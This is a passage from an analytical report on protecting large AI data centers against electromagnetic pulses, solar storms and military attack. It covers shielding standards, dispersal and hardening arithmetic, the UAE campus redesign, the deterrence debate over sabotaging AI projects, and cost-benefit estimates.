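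Ordinary buildings provide some shielding. CISA's rules of thumb are 0 decibels for wood and, for windowless buildings, 10 for concrete, 20 for metal siding and 30 for all-metal construction. A windowless hall with metal siding would reduce the 20,000-volt surge on an indoor cable to about 2,000 volts. Surge protectors on the equipment could provide the remaining protection, because CISA considers a further reduction by a factor of 4 to 8 easy.

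Stronger shielding needs steel plates 3 to 6 millimeters thick on all six sides, including the floor, with every seam welded. Each opening then needs its own treatment:

- Power lines pass through surge arresters, which divert most of the surge to the ground, and then through filters that let the grid's slow alternating current in and keep fast pulses out.
- Data travels on fiber with no metal in the cable. The fiber enters through a narrow metal tube.
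- People enter through two doors with metal seals, and an interlock keeps one of them closed.
- Air flows through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes.
- Welders join metal pipes to the shield around their whole circumference.

The tubes work because a radio wave cannot travel far through a metal passage much narrower than its wavelength. For an air-filled tube of width d in meters, the lowest frequency that gets through is about

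$$f_c = \frac{1.5\times10^8}{d}\ \text{hertz}$$

A tube 10 cm wide blocks everything below 1.5 gigahertz, which is enough for E1. Microwave weapons can reach 10 gigahertz, so protecting against them requires tubes about 1 cm wide. The tubes also have to be at least five times as long as they are wide.

Coolant passages are harder to shield than air vents, because radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air. A 10 cm passage full of water blocks only frequencies below roughly 170 megahertz, and E1 extends to several hundred. Narrower passages would work, but a 50 MW hall needs 1.2 cubic meters of water per second. At 2 meters per second, that would take about 6,000 passages of one square centimeter for supply and as many for return. It may be simpler to keep the loop in unbroken metal pipe, which would act as part of the shield.

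The motors of the outdoor chillers are fairly robust, but their electronic controls belong inside the shield or in small shielded cabinets.

The reference design comes from the US military standard MIL-STD-188-125-1, which applies to sites with critical, time-urgent command and communications missions (Baker, *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*). The standard generally requires 80 decibels of shielding up to 1 gigahertz, and CISA recommends extending this to 10 gigahertz to protect against microwave weapons. According to the standards catalog GlobalSpec (2021), the current version sets performance requirements and leaves the design to the builder.

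Testers measure how much of a radio signal gets through the finished shield and inject pulses into the cables that enter it. In one of the tests CISA lists, a 5,000-ampere pulse on the outside of an exposed signal conduit must leave no more than 0.1 amperes on the wires inside. The tests must continue for the life of the building, since a worn door seal or a new cable hole can ruin the shield.

### Four levels of protection

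CISA grades protection by how long an outage the owner can accept.

| Level | Acceptable outage | Main measures | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer than hours | Lightning-rated surge protectors; unplugged spares in metal containers | One week of fuel |
| 2 | Hours | Surge protectors rated for EMP; fiber; a UPS that always carries the load | Protected from surges on the grid |
| 3 | Minutes | At least 30 decibels of shielding | 30 days |
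| 4 | Seconds | At least 80 decibels, to military standards | More than 30 days, plus an alternative source |

A training run can tolerate hours of downtime, which would put it at level 2. Defense One (2022) quotes federal guidance that owners who can tolerate outages may rely on restarting equipment or repairing it from spares. But an E1 pulse reaches every rack at once, and no operator keeps spares for 100,000 chips. If the pulse destroyed a large share of them, level 2 would have been too little protection.

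The fuel requirement limits the higher levels to small loads. Running a one-gigawatt load on diesel for thirty days would take at least 180 million liters. A control room and checkpoint store that together draw 220 kilowatts would need about 41,000 liters, which is less than two road tankers carry.

The guide also advises against wiring backup generators into an automatic switch connected to the grid, because the long grid line can carry the pulse into the generators' electronics. This conflicts with normal data center practice, since a data center needs that switch to start its generators before the batteries run out. The data center can keep the switch only if the line has very good surge protection.

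### Slow currents in transformers

E3 and solar storms threaten a campus mainly through its grid connection. Large transformers usually have a connection from their high-voltage windings to the ground, called the neutral. The electric field in the soil drives a current up through one neutral, along the power line and down through another. This is a geomagnetically induced current. For a field E, a line of length L and a total resistance R, it is roughly

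$$I = \frac{E\,L}{R}$$

An electric field of 2 volts per kilometer drives 50 amperes through a 100 km line with a resistance of 4 ohms, and a field of 85 volts per kilometer drives 2,125 amperes.

A transformer is built for alternating current, which magnetizes its iron core first one way and then the other. The slow current adds a steady magnetizing force in one direction. During half of each cycle the two combine and saturate the core, meaning the iron can't be magnetized any further. The excess magnetic field spreads into the surrounding steel and heats it. The transformer also draws extra reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing work and lowers the grid's voltage. It also distorts the current with harmonics, which are unwanted multiples of the grid's frequency. Harmonics can trip protective equipment far away, and CISA recommends testing UPS systems against them.

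Voltage can collapse much faster than a transformer overheats. In March 1989, a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in 92 seconds and left six million people without power for nine hours.

A neutral blocking device uses a capacitor in the transformer's neutral connection to block the slow current while letting alternating current through. A bypass closes if a fault sends a large current to ground. Secure the Grid Coalition's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025), which promotes one commercial product, estimates that protecting some 6,000 vulnerable US transformers would cost about $4 billion, or roughly $670,000 each. At that price, protecting four transformers at a gigawatt campus would cost about $2.7 million, far less than the cost of replacing one and waiting two years for the new unit. Blocking the current at one transformer can push more of it through neighboring transformers,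 so the operator has to plan the installation with the utility.

The North American rule, NERC's *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (TPL-007), covers grounded transformers above 200 kilovolts. Grid planners have to study a severe "benchmark" storm at least every five years. A transformer's owner has to assess its heating if planners expect it to carry at least 75 amperes per phase in that storm, or at least 85 amperes per phase in a second, supplemental storm. If the grid fails the test, planners have a year to write a corrective plan. They then normally have two years to change procedures and four to install new hardware.

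TPL-007 applies to grid planners and to owners of transmission equipment and generators. A company that owns only its campus substation may therefore have no duty to check its own transformers.

### Recent storms and the time they leave

In May 2024, the largest geomagnetic storm in two decades reached Earth. NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) describes scattered effects: a nuclear plant reduced its output to protect a transformer, filters on a 345-kilovolt line tripped, and voltage oscillated at a solar plant and a battery bank. The voltage oscillation matters to campuses that rely on large batteries.

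*Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* (Olson, 2026) reports that the grid nevertheless served all its customers. Neutral currents exceeded 90 amperes in five of NERC's six regions. Since three phases share a neutral, 90 amperes is about 30 per phase, well below the 75 amperes at which TPL-007 requires a heating study. The storm therefore probably didn't bring most transformers near their limits.

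Prepared grid operators could reduce the currents that solar storms induce in power lines. Mac Manus (2025), in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 "Gannon" G5*, reports that New Zealand's grid operator carried out a rehearsed plan during the May 2024 storm. The highest current afterward was about 113 amperes, compared with about 200 in a model of the same storm without the plan.

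Another storm followed in November 2025, but as of April 2026 Olson had no reports of storm-related equipment outages for that year. Rarer storms could be much worse. Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026) reports on a study that found widespread potential for grid failure on the East Coast in a once-in-250-years storm. However, Girgis (2018) found that no structural part of TVA's 500-kilovolt transformers would exceed 140°C in the benchmark storm.

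Solar storms give some warning because astronomers see the eruption, and the cloud usually takes two to four days to arrive. The one that struck on January 19, 2026 took only 25 hours, according to SpaceWeatherLive's *CME impact! S4 solar radiation storm* (2026). A storm's strength depends on the magnetic field inside the cloud, which satellites can measure only when the cloud reaches them, about 1.5 million km from Earth. According to CISA, this leaves 20 to 45 minutes of warning. At the January cloud's average speed of almost 1,700 km per second, it would leave only about 15 minutes. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes ahead, where damage is likely.

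After a solar storm warning, a campus can use the first day to put transformers under maintenance back into service and test its generators. In the last 20 minutes before the storm arrives, it can send a 28-terabyte checkpoint off site over a 400-gigabit link, which takes about 9 minutes. If it can run on its own generation, it can also disconnect from the long power lines in which the storm induces current.

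Running a gigawatt campus on diesel for three days costs at least $18 million, while halting its computing for three days costs at least $82 million at the earnings estimate used earlier. Staying connected to the grid during the May 2024 storm would have cost nothing extra. A sensible rule is to start the generators when satellites confirm an extreme storm, and to disconnect only if current or temperature in the campus's own transformers reaches a set limit. The operator should agree on this rule with the utility beforehand, because suddenly losing a gigawatt of load can disturb the grid.

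CISA puts the warning time for HEMP at zero to several minutes, so protection has to be in place and working at all times.

### How severe would a nuclear pulse be?

William Graham, chairman of the EMP commission set up by the US Congress, warned that a year-long national blackout could kill most Americans. The commission scaled up E3 measurements from two Soviet tests in 1962 and recommended planning for as much as 85 volts per kilometer in the southern United States. It intended this figure as an upper bound and assumed that the ground conducts equally well everywhere. A strong field would cause a year-long blackout only if equipment failed over a wide area and the lack of power crippled repairs.

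In 2019, after three years of laboratory tests and modeling, EPRI reached a milder conclusion: a pulse could damage electronics on the transmission system and even cause a regional voltage collapse, but the evidence did not support a national blackout of months or years, Power Magazine reports. According to Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019), possible damage to large transformers was minimal. One likely reason is that E3 lasts only minutes, so the metal has little time to heat up.

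Critics soon replied. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argues that the grid would not be effectively protected if the government relied on EPRI's methods. Secure the Grid Coalition's *EPRI EMP Report* points out that the study was partly funded by 56 utilities, which would have to pay for protection. The other side has connections too, since Baker, a principal author of CISA's guide, was a senior scientist for the commission.

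For a data center, the more important objection to EPRI's work is its limited scope. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton says the work had so far covered only the transmission system, while a pulse "would hit everything". Even if EPRI is right about transformers, a campus could keep its grid connection but lose its pumps. If the commission is right, no realistic fuel reserve would outlast the blackout, and the run could continue only from a checkpoint on another continent.

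### What shielding costs

CISA expects level 4 protection to add 1 to 5% to the cost of a new system, and level 3 to add far less than 1% at many sites. At that rate, level 4 protection would add $90 million to $450 million to the cost of a gigawatt campus that costs $9 billion without chips. However, Interference Technology's *Resiliency of Critical Infrastructure* says that military standards are sometimes very costly and impractical for private owners.

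The table roughly estimates how much the cost of shielding depends on the size of the shielded space. It assumes that welded steel costs $1,500 per square meter and that each set of filters and arresters costs $100,000 and can carry 1,200 amperes per phase at 415 volts. It leaves out doors, cooling openings and testing.

| Shielded space | Steel surface | Load | Filter sets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
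| Hall, 100 × 50 × 6 meters | 11,800 square meters | 50 MW | 58 | $24 million |
| Control room, 20 × 10 × 4 meters | 640 square meters | 200 kW | 1 | $1.1 million |
| Checkpoint store, 6 × 4 × 3 meters | 108 square meters | 20 kW | 1 | $0.3 million |

Shielding twenty such halls would cost about $470 million, just above CISA's range. The shields would protect the chips, but operations could not resume unless the pumps, generators and cooling controls also survived. Shielding only the control room and checkpoint store would cost less than $2 million. This would preserve the training state and the means to restart, but it would leave the chips unprotected.

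Adding a shield to a working hall is much more expensive, because the steel also has to go under the floor. If the work closed a 50 MW hall for three months, the lost computing would be worth at least $125 million, five times the cost of the shield. In *EMP/HEMP Resilience*, Murch (2026) advises owners of existing buildings to budget for small improvements as part of regular maintenance. At a data center, these could include better surge protectors, fiber in place of the remaining copper control cables, and metal cabinets for pump controls.

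Small shielded rooms are easier to add because factories can make them in panels that bolt together. An offline checkpoint is even easier to protect, since unplugged disks sealed in a well-made metal container meet CISA's level 1 advice for spare electronics. The container costs perhaps a few hundred dollars.

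## Hardening, spreading or moving compute as a strategy

Hardening uses concrete, soil and steel to protect a site in place. An owner who expects an attack can also spread the compute across many sites or try to conceal its location. Military planners weighed hardening, dispersal and concealment against one another during the Cold War when deciding where to keep nuclear missiles.

### How planners protected missiles

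In the 1960s, the United States put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground concrete silos, far enough apart that one warhead could destroy only one missile. Then Soviet missiles became more accurate. Halving a warhead's miss distance raises the peak pressure on a silo as much as making the explosion eight times larger, and by the 1970s many planners doubted that stronger concrete could still protect the missiles.

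In 1979, the Carter administration chose to combine dispersal with concealment. It planned 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah for 200 new MX missiles, which trucks would move among the shelters in secret. An attacker who did not know which shelters were full would need 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying all the missiles, or 23 per missile, but would need only 200 after learning their locations. The plan also required a great deal of land and water, and local opposition was strong. The Reagan administration dropped it in 1981 and eventually put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos.

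Submarines need no shelters because the ocean hides them. A small fleet can carry a large share of a country's warheads, and an attacker who cannot find the boats gains little from having more weapons.

### Why chips are harder to hide

A data center is harder to fake than a missile shelter, because an empty shelter can look exactly like a full one while an empty data hall gives off no heat. A convincing decoy for a gigawatt campus would have to use roughly a gigawatt of power. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $530 million a year, and the decoy would occupy a grid connection that could have powered real chips.

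Chips are also hard to move because they depend on power and cooling. Moving a gigawatt campus would mean disconnecting up to 10,000 racks and reconnecting them at another site that already had a gigawatt of power available. Unlike a missile submarine, which does its job by staying silent for months, idle chips do no work and lose value as newer ones appear.

A few missiles that survive an attack may be enough to deter an enemy, but a training run left with a few percent of its chips has practically stopped. The surviving chips also have to keep working for weeks afterward.

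The job, however, is far easier to move than a missile. An operator with 20 similar sites could keep secret which one hosts its most important run and move the run from time to time. A checkpoint can cross a fast link in minutes, although loading and testing it take longer. An attacker who disabled ten of the sites would have only a 50% chance of hitting the right one. This resembles the MX plan, except that every site does useful work. Staff could leak the location, and the power swings of a synchronous run might reveal it, which is another reason to smooth those swings.

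### How many weapons it takes

The benefits of dispersal, hardening and interception multiply. Suppose the compute is on equal sites, an attacker needs h hits to disable one, and defenders stop a share p of the weapons. If m is the smallest number of sites that together hold at least half the compute, the attacker needs on average

$$W = \frac{m\,h}{1-p}$$

weapons to disable half of it. The table assumes two hits for an ordinary site, six for a hardened one and, where there is air defense, an interception rate of 75%. These values are illustrative, not measurements.

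| Sites | Sites to disable | Ordinary | Hardened | Ordinary, with interception | Hardened, with interception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 24 | 72 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 240 |

An attacker usually wants to be confident of success, which takes more weapons than the average suggests. Against a single ordinary site with interception, 8 weapons score two hits on average, but the attacker needs 15 for a 90% chance of two hits.

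The calculation assumes that a few hits can disable a site of any size, because all its halls share power and cooling equipment. If an operator divided one campus into 20 groups of halls, each with its own power and cooling, the campus would count as 20 sites against these weapons. A flood, a grid failure or a nuclear weapon could still stop the whole campus.

Even 240 weapons is a small number for a large war. Ukraine's air force has counted more than 5,000 Russian attack drones and decoys in a single month. Dispersal and hardening can put half the compute beyond the reach of a small raid, but against a major power with weapons in range they mostly delay the loss of compute. The operator then has to repair sites faster than the attacker can disable them.

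### When twenty sites count as five

Sites that share a supply can fail together. The next table assumes that the shared equipment also takes two hits and that the sites have no backup for it.

| What 20 sites share | Independent groups | Weapons to disable half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| One substation for every four sites | 5 | 6 |
| One gas pipeline for all of them | 1 | 2 |

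Hardening the halls does not change the lower two rows. An operator could spend heavily on concrete for all 20 sites and still be no better protected than with five ordinary ones. The remedies are on-site fuel, a second supply and spare transformers. Spare transformers are the most urgent, because crews may fix a pipeline within days or weeks, while a new transformer can take years to arrive.

One war, earthquake or grid collapse may disable every site in a region, even though no single weapon would. If 20 sites each have an independent 2% chance of destruction during a run, the chance of losing ten or more is less than one in 100 billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that disables the whole region, the chance of losing at least half the sites rises to about 1%, however many sites the region has.

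### Dividing the air defense

The 75% interception rate also leaves out the fact that a defender who splits the compute usually has to split the interceptors too. Suppose a country has 40 interceptors and each stops one weapon. If all 40 guard a single ordinary site, the attacker needs 42 weapons. With five sites and eight interceptors at each, the attacker picks three sites and needs 30. With 20 sites and two interceptors at each, the attacker needs 40. Dispersal gains the defender nothing in either case, because many interceptors are guarding sites that the attacker leaves alone.

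Hardening restores the advantage. If each site takes six hits, the numbers become 46, 42 and 80. Mobile launchers may also help, because an attacker who does not know where they are has to allow for them everywhere. Unlike chips, interceptors are easy to move and need no gigawatt power connection.

Air defense can cost far more than the drones it stops. A Patriot interceptor costs about $3 million by the Ukrainian estimate mentioned earlier, while a simple long-range drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are cheaper but protect a smaller area. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that air defense and hardening are costly and may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence. Debris from an intercepted drone can also fall on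 the site, so even a well-defended cooling yard benefits from screens.

### The UAE redesign

The United Arab Emirates is weighing these options for one of the world's largest AI projects, the UAE–US AI Campus, which was planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity on 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company controlled by the country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. Officials began to review the plans soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at Gulf states. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces named the first phase of the campus as a potential target in a published video.

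Reuters reported the redesign on September 11, 2026, on the word of six people familiar with it. Four of them said that the project would now likely become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. The authorities were also considering:

- building some of the halls underground
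- placing facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast
- drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling

The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was expected to continue with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its specifics were "subject to continuous review" against security and resilience standards. Both accounts can be true, since construction of the first gigawatt can continue while the government revises its plans for the other four.

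Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that Dubai is also considering underground facilities for its new main airport.

In December, G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the campus's first two buildings, with 200 MW of computing capacity, and was preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that Khazna will soon deliver a separate 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman.

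Spreading the remaining capacity within the UAE would protect against a raid better than against a long campaign. Suppose the first gigawatt stays on one site and the other four go to 16 sites of 250 MW each. To disable half the capacity, an attacker would need to reach the large site and six small ones. That is seven sites, compared with ten if the operator had divided all 5 gigawatts equally among 20, but it is still far better than one campus. However, every site would be exposed to the same war, and Amazon lost two zones at once to weapons that could reach both.

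Data halls built inside mountains for military data are the easiest part of this strategy to justify because they can be small, although their chillers would still have to be outside.

### Compute that moves

Small data centers can already travel by truck. The American company Armada sells self-contained modules that run wherever there is electricity. It has joined with Traysar, the developer of a truck-based drilling platform called Terminus, to study burying these modules for the US military. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) ("Traysar and Armada are developing quickly buried AI data centers for the American military") describes a plan to link many buried sites so that critical work never depends on a single one. It lists Armada's largest module, Orion, at 10 MW and the next largest, Leviathan, at 1.77 MW.

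The table compares mobile compute with the 1,037 MW of computing power that Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle. The figures for the ship and the satellite are rough assumptions.

| Carrier | Power of each | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leviathan module | 1.77 MW | 586 |
| Orion module | 10 MW | 104 |
| Large ship | 50 MW | 21 |
| Satellite with about as much power as the International Space Station | 0.1 MW | About 10,000 |

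An Orion module could hold the equivalent of about 11,600 H100s at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI reports for Colossus 2. That is not far below the 16,000 GPUs on which Meta trained Llama 3, and it is plenty for serving many copies of a finished model. But a diesel-powered module needs 60,000 to 65,000 liters a day, or about two road tankers, and the trucks would help an observer find it. It also does no computing while it moves, so a module that spends two days in every ten on the road loses a fifth of its computing time.

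Buried modules give up that mobility in exchange for cover. They still need power and cooling, so they suit command posts and other small, urgent tasks better than training.

A data center on a ship would have unlimited cooling water. Generating 50 MW burns about 240 tons of fuel a day, so 5,000 tons would last three weeks. Networking is a harder problem than fuel, because even a large satellite gateway carries less than a sixth of the traffic that one learner of a 2-trillion-parameter model exchanges. The ship could serve users or store checkpoints at sea, but to join a frontier training run it would probably have to moor beside a fiber landing, where it would be as easy to find as a building.

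In orbit, sunlight supplies the power and radiators have to remove all the heat. A flat radiator of area A that emits from both sides gives off

$$P = 2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4 A$$

where ε is its efficiency as an emitter, T its temperature in kelvins, and σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. With ε = 0.9 and a temperature of 27°C (300 kelvins), each square meter emits about 830 watts. One gigawatt therefore needs about 1.2 square kilometers of radiator, ignoring the heat it absorbs from the Earth and the Sun, and about 3 square kilometers of solar panels at 25% efficiency. The startup Starcloud put a single H100 in orbit in November 2025.

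Putting compute in orbit disperses it but does not hide it, because anyone with the right radar can track a satellite and predict its path. A nuclear explosion in space can also fill low orbits with radiation that damages satellites for months, as an American test did in 1962. Laser links between satellites may eventually make orbital clusters useful for training, but the clusters would not be safe from a nuclear-armed enemy.

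### Would protected compute make war less likely?

One influential proposal for avoiding war over AI works only while AI projects remain vulnerable to attack, although most operators would like their sites to survive one. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly every mental task) and use it to dominate. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first, by hacking if possible and by physical attack if necessary. In their view, if every side expects this, nobody will dare to race ahead. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

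Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that an attacker could not count on success, because owners can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it in hardened halls. If sabotage might fail, and might also start a nuclear war, a threat to use it is hard to believe. They describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits.

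A defender of the proposal, replying beneath their essay, agreed that hardening and dispersing compute would be attractive ways to escape MAIM. The defender argued that states should therefore work to preserve their mutual vulnerability, for example by agreeing to keep compute centralized or by threatening a large underground data center while it is still under construction.

Hendrycks and Khoja later defended MAIM on practical grounds. They doubt that anyone can easily bury a frontier site, and they argue that closing all the weak points would take so much time and money that a racing state would fall behind. They say hardening would also reveal the state's intentions and give rivals a reason to escalate. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program rather than to nuclear retaliation, because MAIM disables a project before it becomes dangerous.

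The underlying disagreement is about whether a frontier campus is more like a missile silo or a uranium-enrichment plant. Hardening a silo can calm a crisis, because its owner no longer has to fire the missile first or lose it. An enrichment plant is different, because hardening it can look like preparation to build a bomb. Iran put its Fordow plant under a mountain, and it was still attacked in 2025.

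In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts Cold War logic, in which peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike. He recommends hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening AI infrastructure, and formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He adds that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That is true of AI infrastructure as a whole, but much less clearly true of the few sites large enough for a frontier training run. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to make its AI ecosystem resilient, whatever course the technology takes.

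Partial protection could be worse than either full protection or none. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival that still wants to stop them has only missiles left. Dispersal also makes progress harder to observe. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that a state might then miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project by mistake. He notes that the AI-assisted inspection tools the proposal relies on to address this problem do not yet exist.

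Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the dispute, with China as the state that threatens sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together,

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%$$

is his estimate of the chance that such threats or attacks slow AI by at least six months. These are personal judgments, and he treats them as largely independent although he says that each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. They think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving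 itself at great speed.

Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. People who would rather see the United States race should want hardened sites and training that can continue across many of them.

Many of the measures an operator would take after the strikes in the Gulf fall outside this dispute. Nets over a cooling yard and walls between halls help against a few drones, but they barely affect whether a superpower could disable the campus. Halls deep underground and training runs that can continue after losing a site could affect that, and a government that encourages them should expect its rivals to notice.

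## What protection costs and when it pays

Most owners will choose among nets, concrete and spare clusters by comparing the price of each with the losses it could prevent. Those losses depend first on the site's value, most of which is in the chips.

### The price of a gigawatt

Recent cost estimates for a one-gigawatt AI site range from about $31 billion to $47 billion. Sina's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026) ("Bloomberg Intelligence analyzes AI data center costs") gives the lowest, for a site in Abilene, Texas. The highest comes from the chairman of Foxconn, which makes AI servers, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Three other estimates fall between them, from the economist Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the research firm Bernstein, cited in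 Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) ("Bernstein breaks down the cost of AI infrastructure").

| Estimate for 1 gigawatt | Total | Computing hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $30.7 billion | $17.1 billion (56%) | $13.6 billion |
| Bernstein, with Nvidia's Rubin chips | $39.5 billion | $26.8 billion (68%) | $12.7 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | $28 billion (68%) | $13 billion |
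| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $30 billion (68%) | $14 billion |
| Foxconn | $47 billion | $32.4 billion (69%) | $14.6 billion |

The last column hardly varies, so the estimates differ mainly in chip costs. Foxconn and Bernstein both assume 3,557 racks, but Foxconn prices each at $9.1 million and Bernstein at $7.5 million, which explains $5.6 billion of the $7.5 billion difference between their estimates. The cost also depends on what the gigawatt includes. Epoch AI's $44 billion covers a gigawatt of server power, while a gigawatt for the whole facility, including cooling, costs closer to $30 billion.

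Bernstein divides its $12.7 billion into $4.5 billion for land and buildings, $3.2 billion for power equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other mechanical and electrical work. The building that a hardening project would strengthen therefore accounts for little more than a tenth of the total.

The chips also lose value much faster than the building. According to Eastmoney, Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five and Microsoft over two to six. Spread evenly over six years, the cost of Bernstein's site comes to $6.6 billion a year, about five times its electricity bill. A concrete shell can last for decades and protect several generations of chips. Replacing a building has also become more expensive, with construction costs per megawatt 39% higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to PitchBook.

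### The price of an idle day

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $13 billion if the chips last only three years. The owner's loss from an outage depends on what the chips would have been doing.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, assume that compute ordinarily rents for about $12 billion per gigawatt per year. They estimate that large capacity at short notice costs up to $50 billion, and that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion by selling access to their models. OpenAI's actual revenue was far lower. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* reports more than $20 billion of annualized revenue in 2025 on about 1.9 gigawatts, much of which was used for research or free users.

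| Way of valuing 1 gigawatt | Per year | Per idle day |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's full cost | $8.5 billion | $23 million |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $10.5 billion | $29 million |
| Ordinary rent | $12 billion | $33 million |
| Rent at short notice | Up to $50 billion | Up to $137 million |
| Selling access to frontier models | Over $100 billion | Over $274 million |

The high rents apply only to short contracts. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, values a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found contracts of three to six months at that price, but rents in contracts of five years or more were between a quarter and just under half of it. Someone who has just lost a campus would be renting at short-term rates.

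Research has no market price, but the cost of the compute is a reasonable minimum for its value, since the laboratory chose to spend that much. A delay could cost the laboratory far more if a competitor finishes first.

### The break-even rule

A protective measure pays for itself if

$$p \times L \times T > C$$

where p is the probability of an attack in a given year, L the loss that the measure would avert in that attack, T the number of years it is in use and C its cost. The break-even probability is C/(L × T).

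Suppose that a site costs $30 billion, that an attack would destroy all of it, and that $3 billion of protection would save four fifths, or $24 billion. If the protection is useful for five years, it breaks even at

$$\frac{3}{24 \times 5} = 2.5\%\ \text{a year}$$

which is about a 12% chance of at least one attack in five years. All these inputs are assumptions. The next table changes one at a time.

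| Assumption changed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| The protection costs $1 billion | 0.8% |
| The protection costs $6 billion | 5% |
| It averts $12 billion, because it fails in half the attacks that it should stop | 5% |
| It averts $15 billion, because the site has lost value | 4% |
| It averts $48 billion, because replacement compute is expensive | 1.25% |
| It is useful for 2 years | 6.25% |
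| It is useful for 20 years, with new chips every 5 | 0.6% |

The example values old chips as if they were new, and the $15 billion row corrects for this. If $20 billion of chips lose their value evenly over five years, and the site's other $10 billion does so over twenty, the site is worth $18.75 billion on average during the first five years. Four fifths of that is $15 billion.

The $48 billion row adds the cost of lost time, which in a tight market can exceed the owner's loss from the destruction of the campus itself. The value of the destroyed chips already includes the work they would have done, so only the extra cost of replacing that work is added. Renting a gigawatt for a year at $50 billion, instead of owning one for $8.5 billion, adds $41.5 billion. If protection averts four fifths of this as well, the total comes to about $48 billion.

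The 20-year row looks too favorable because it excludes interest. Epoch AI's model includes an annual charge of about 13% of a facility's cost to cover wear and the return investors expect. At that rate, $3 billion of concrete costs $390 million a year and breaks even at 1.6%.

Nobody can measure p well. Before the Gulf strikes of March 2026, a planner working from past attacks on large cloud sites would have put it near zero. The risk at a campus in the American Midwest is surely much lower than in the Gulf, but it could change within weeks, and concrete structures take many months to build. That favors measures an owner can add quickly and designs that allow for heavier ones later, such as foundations strong enough to support a roof added afterward.

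### Fences, drone defenses and idle clusters

Even a very small risk can justify cheap measures. Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* quotes a security company's estimate of $5 million to $20 million for fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers, even at smaller facilities. Counter-drone systems cost from a couple of hundred thousand dollars to the low millions, and more at larger sites.

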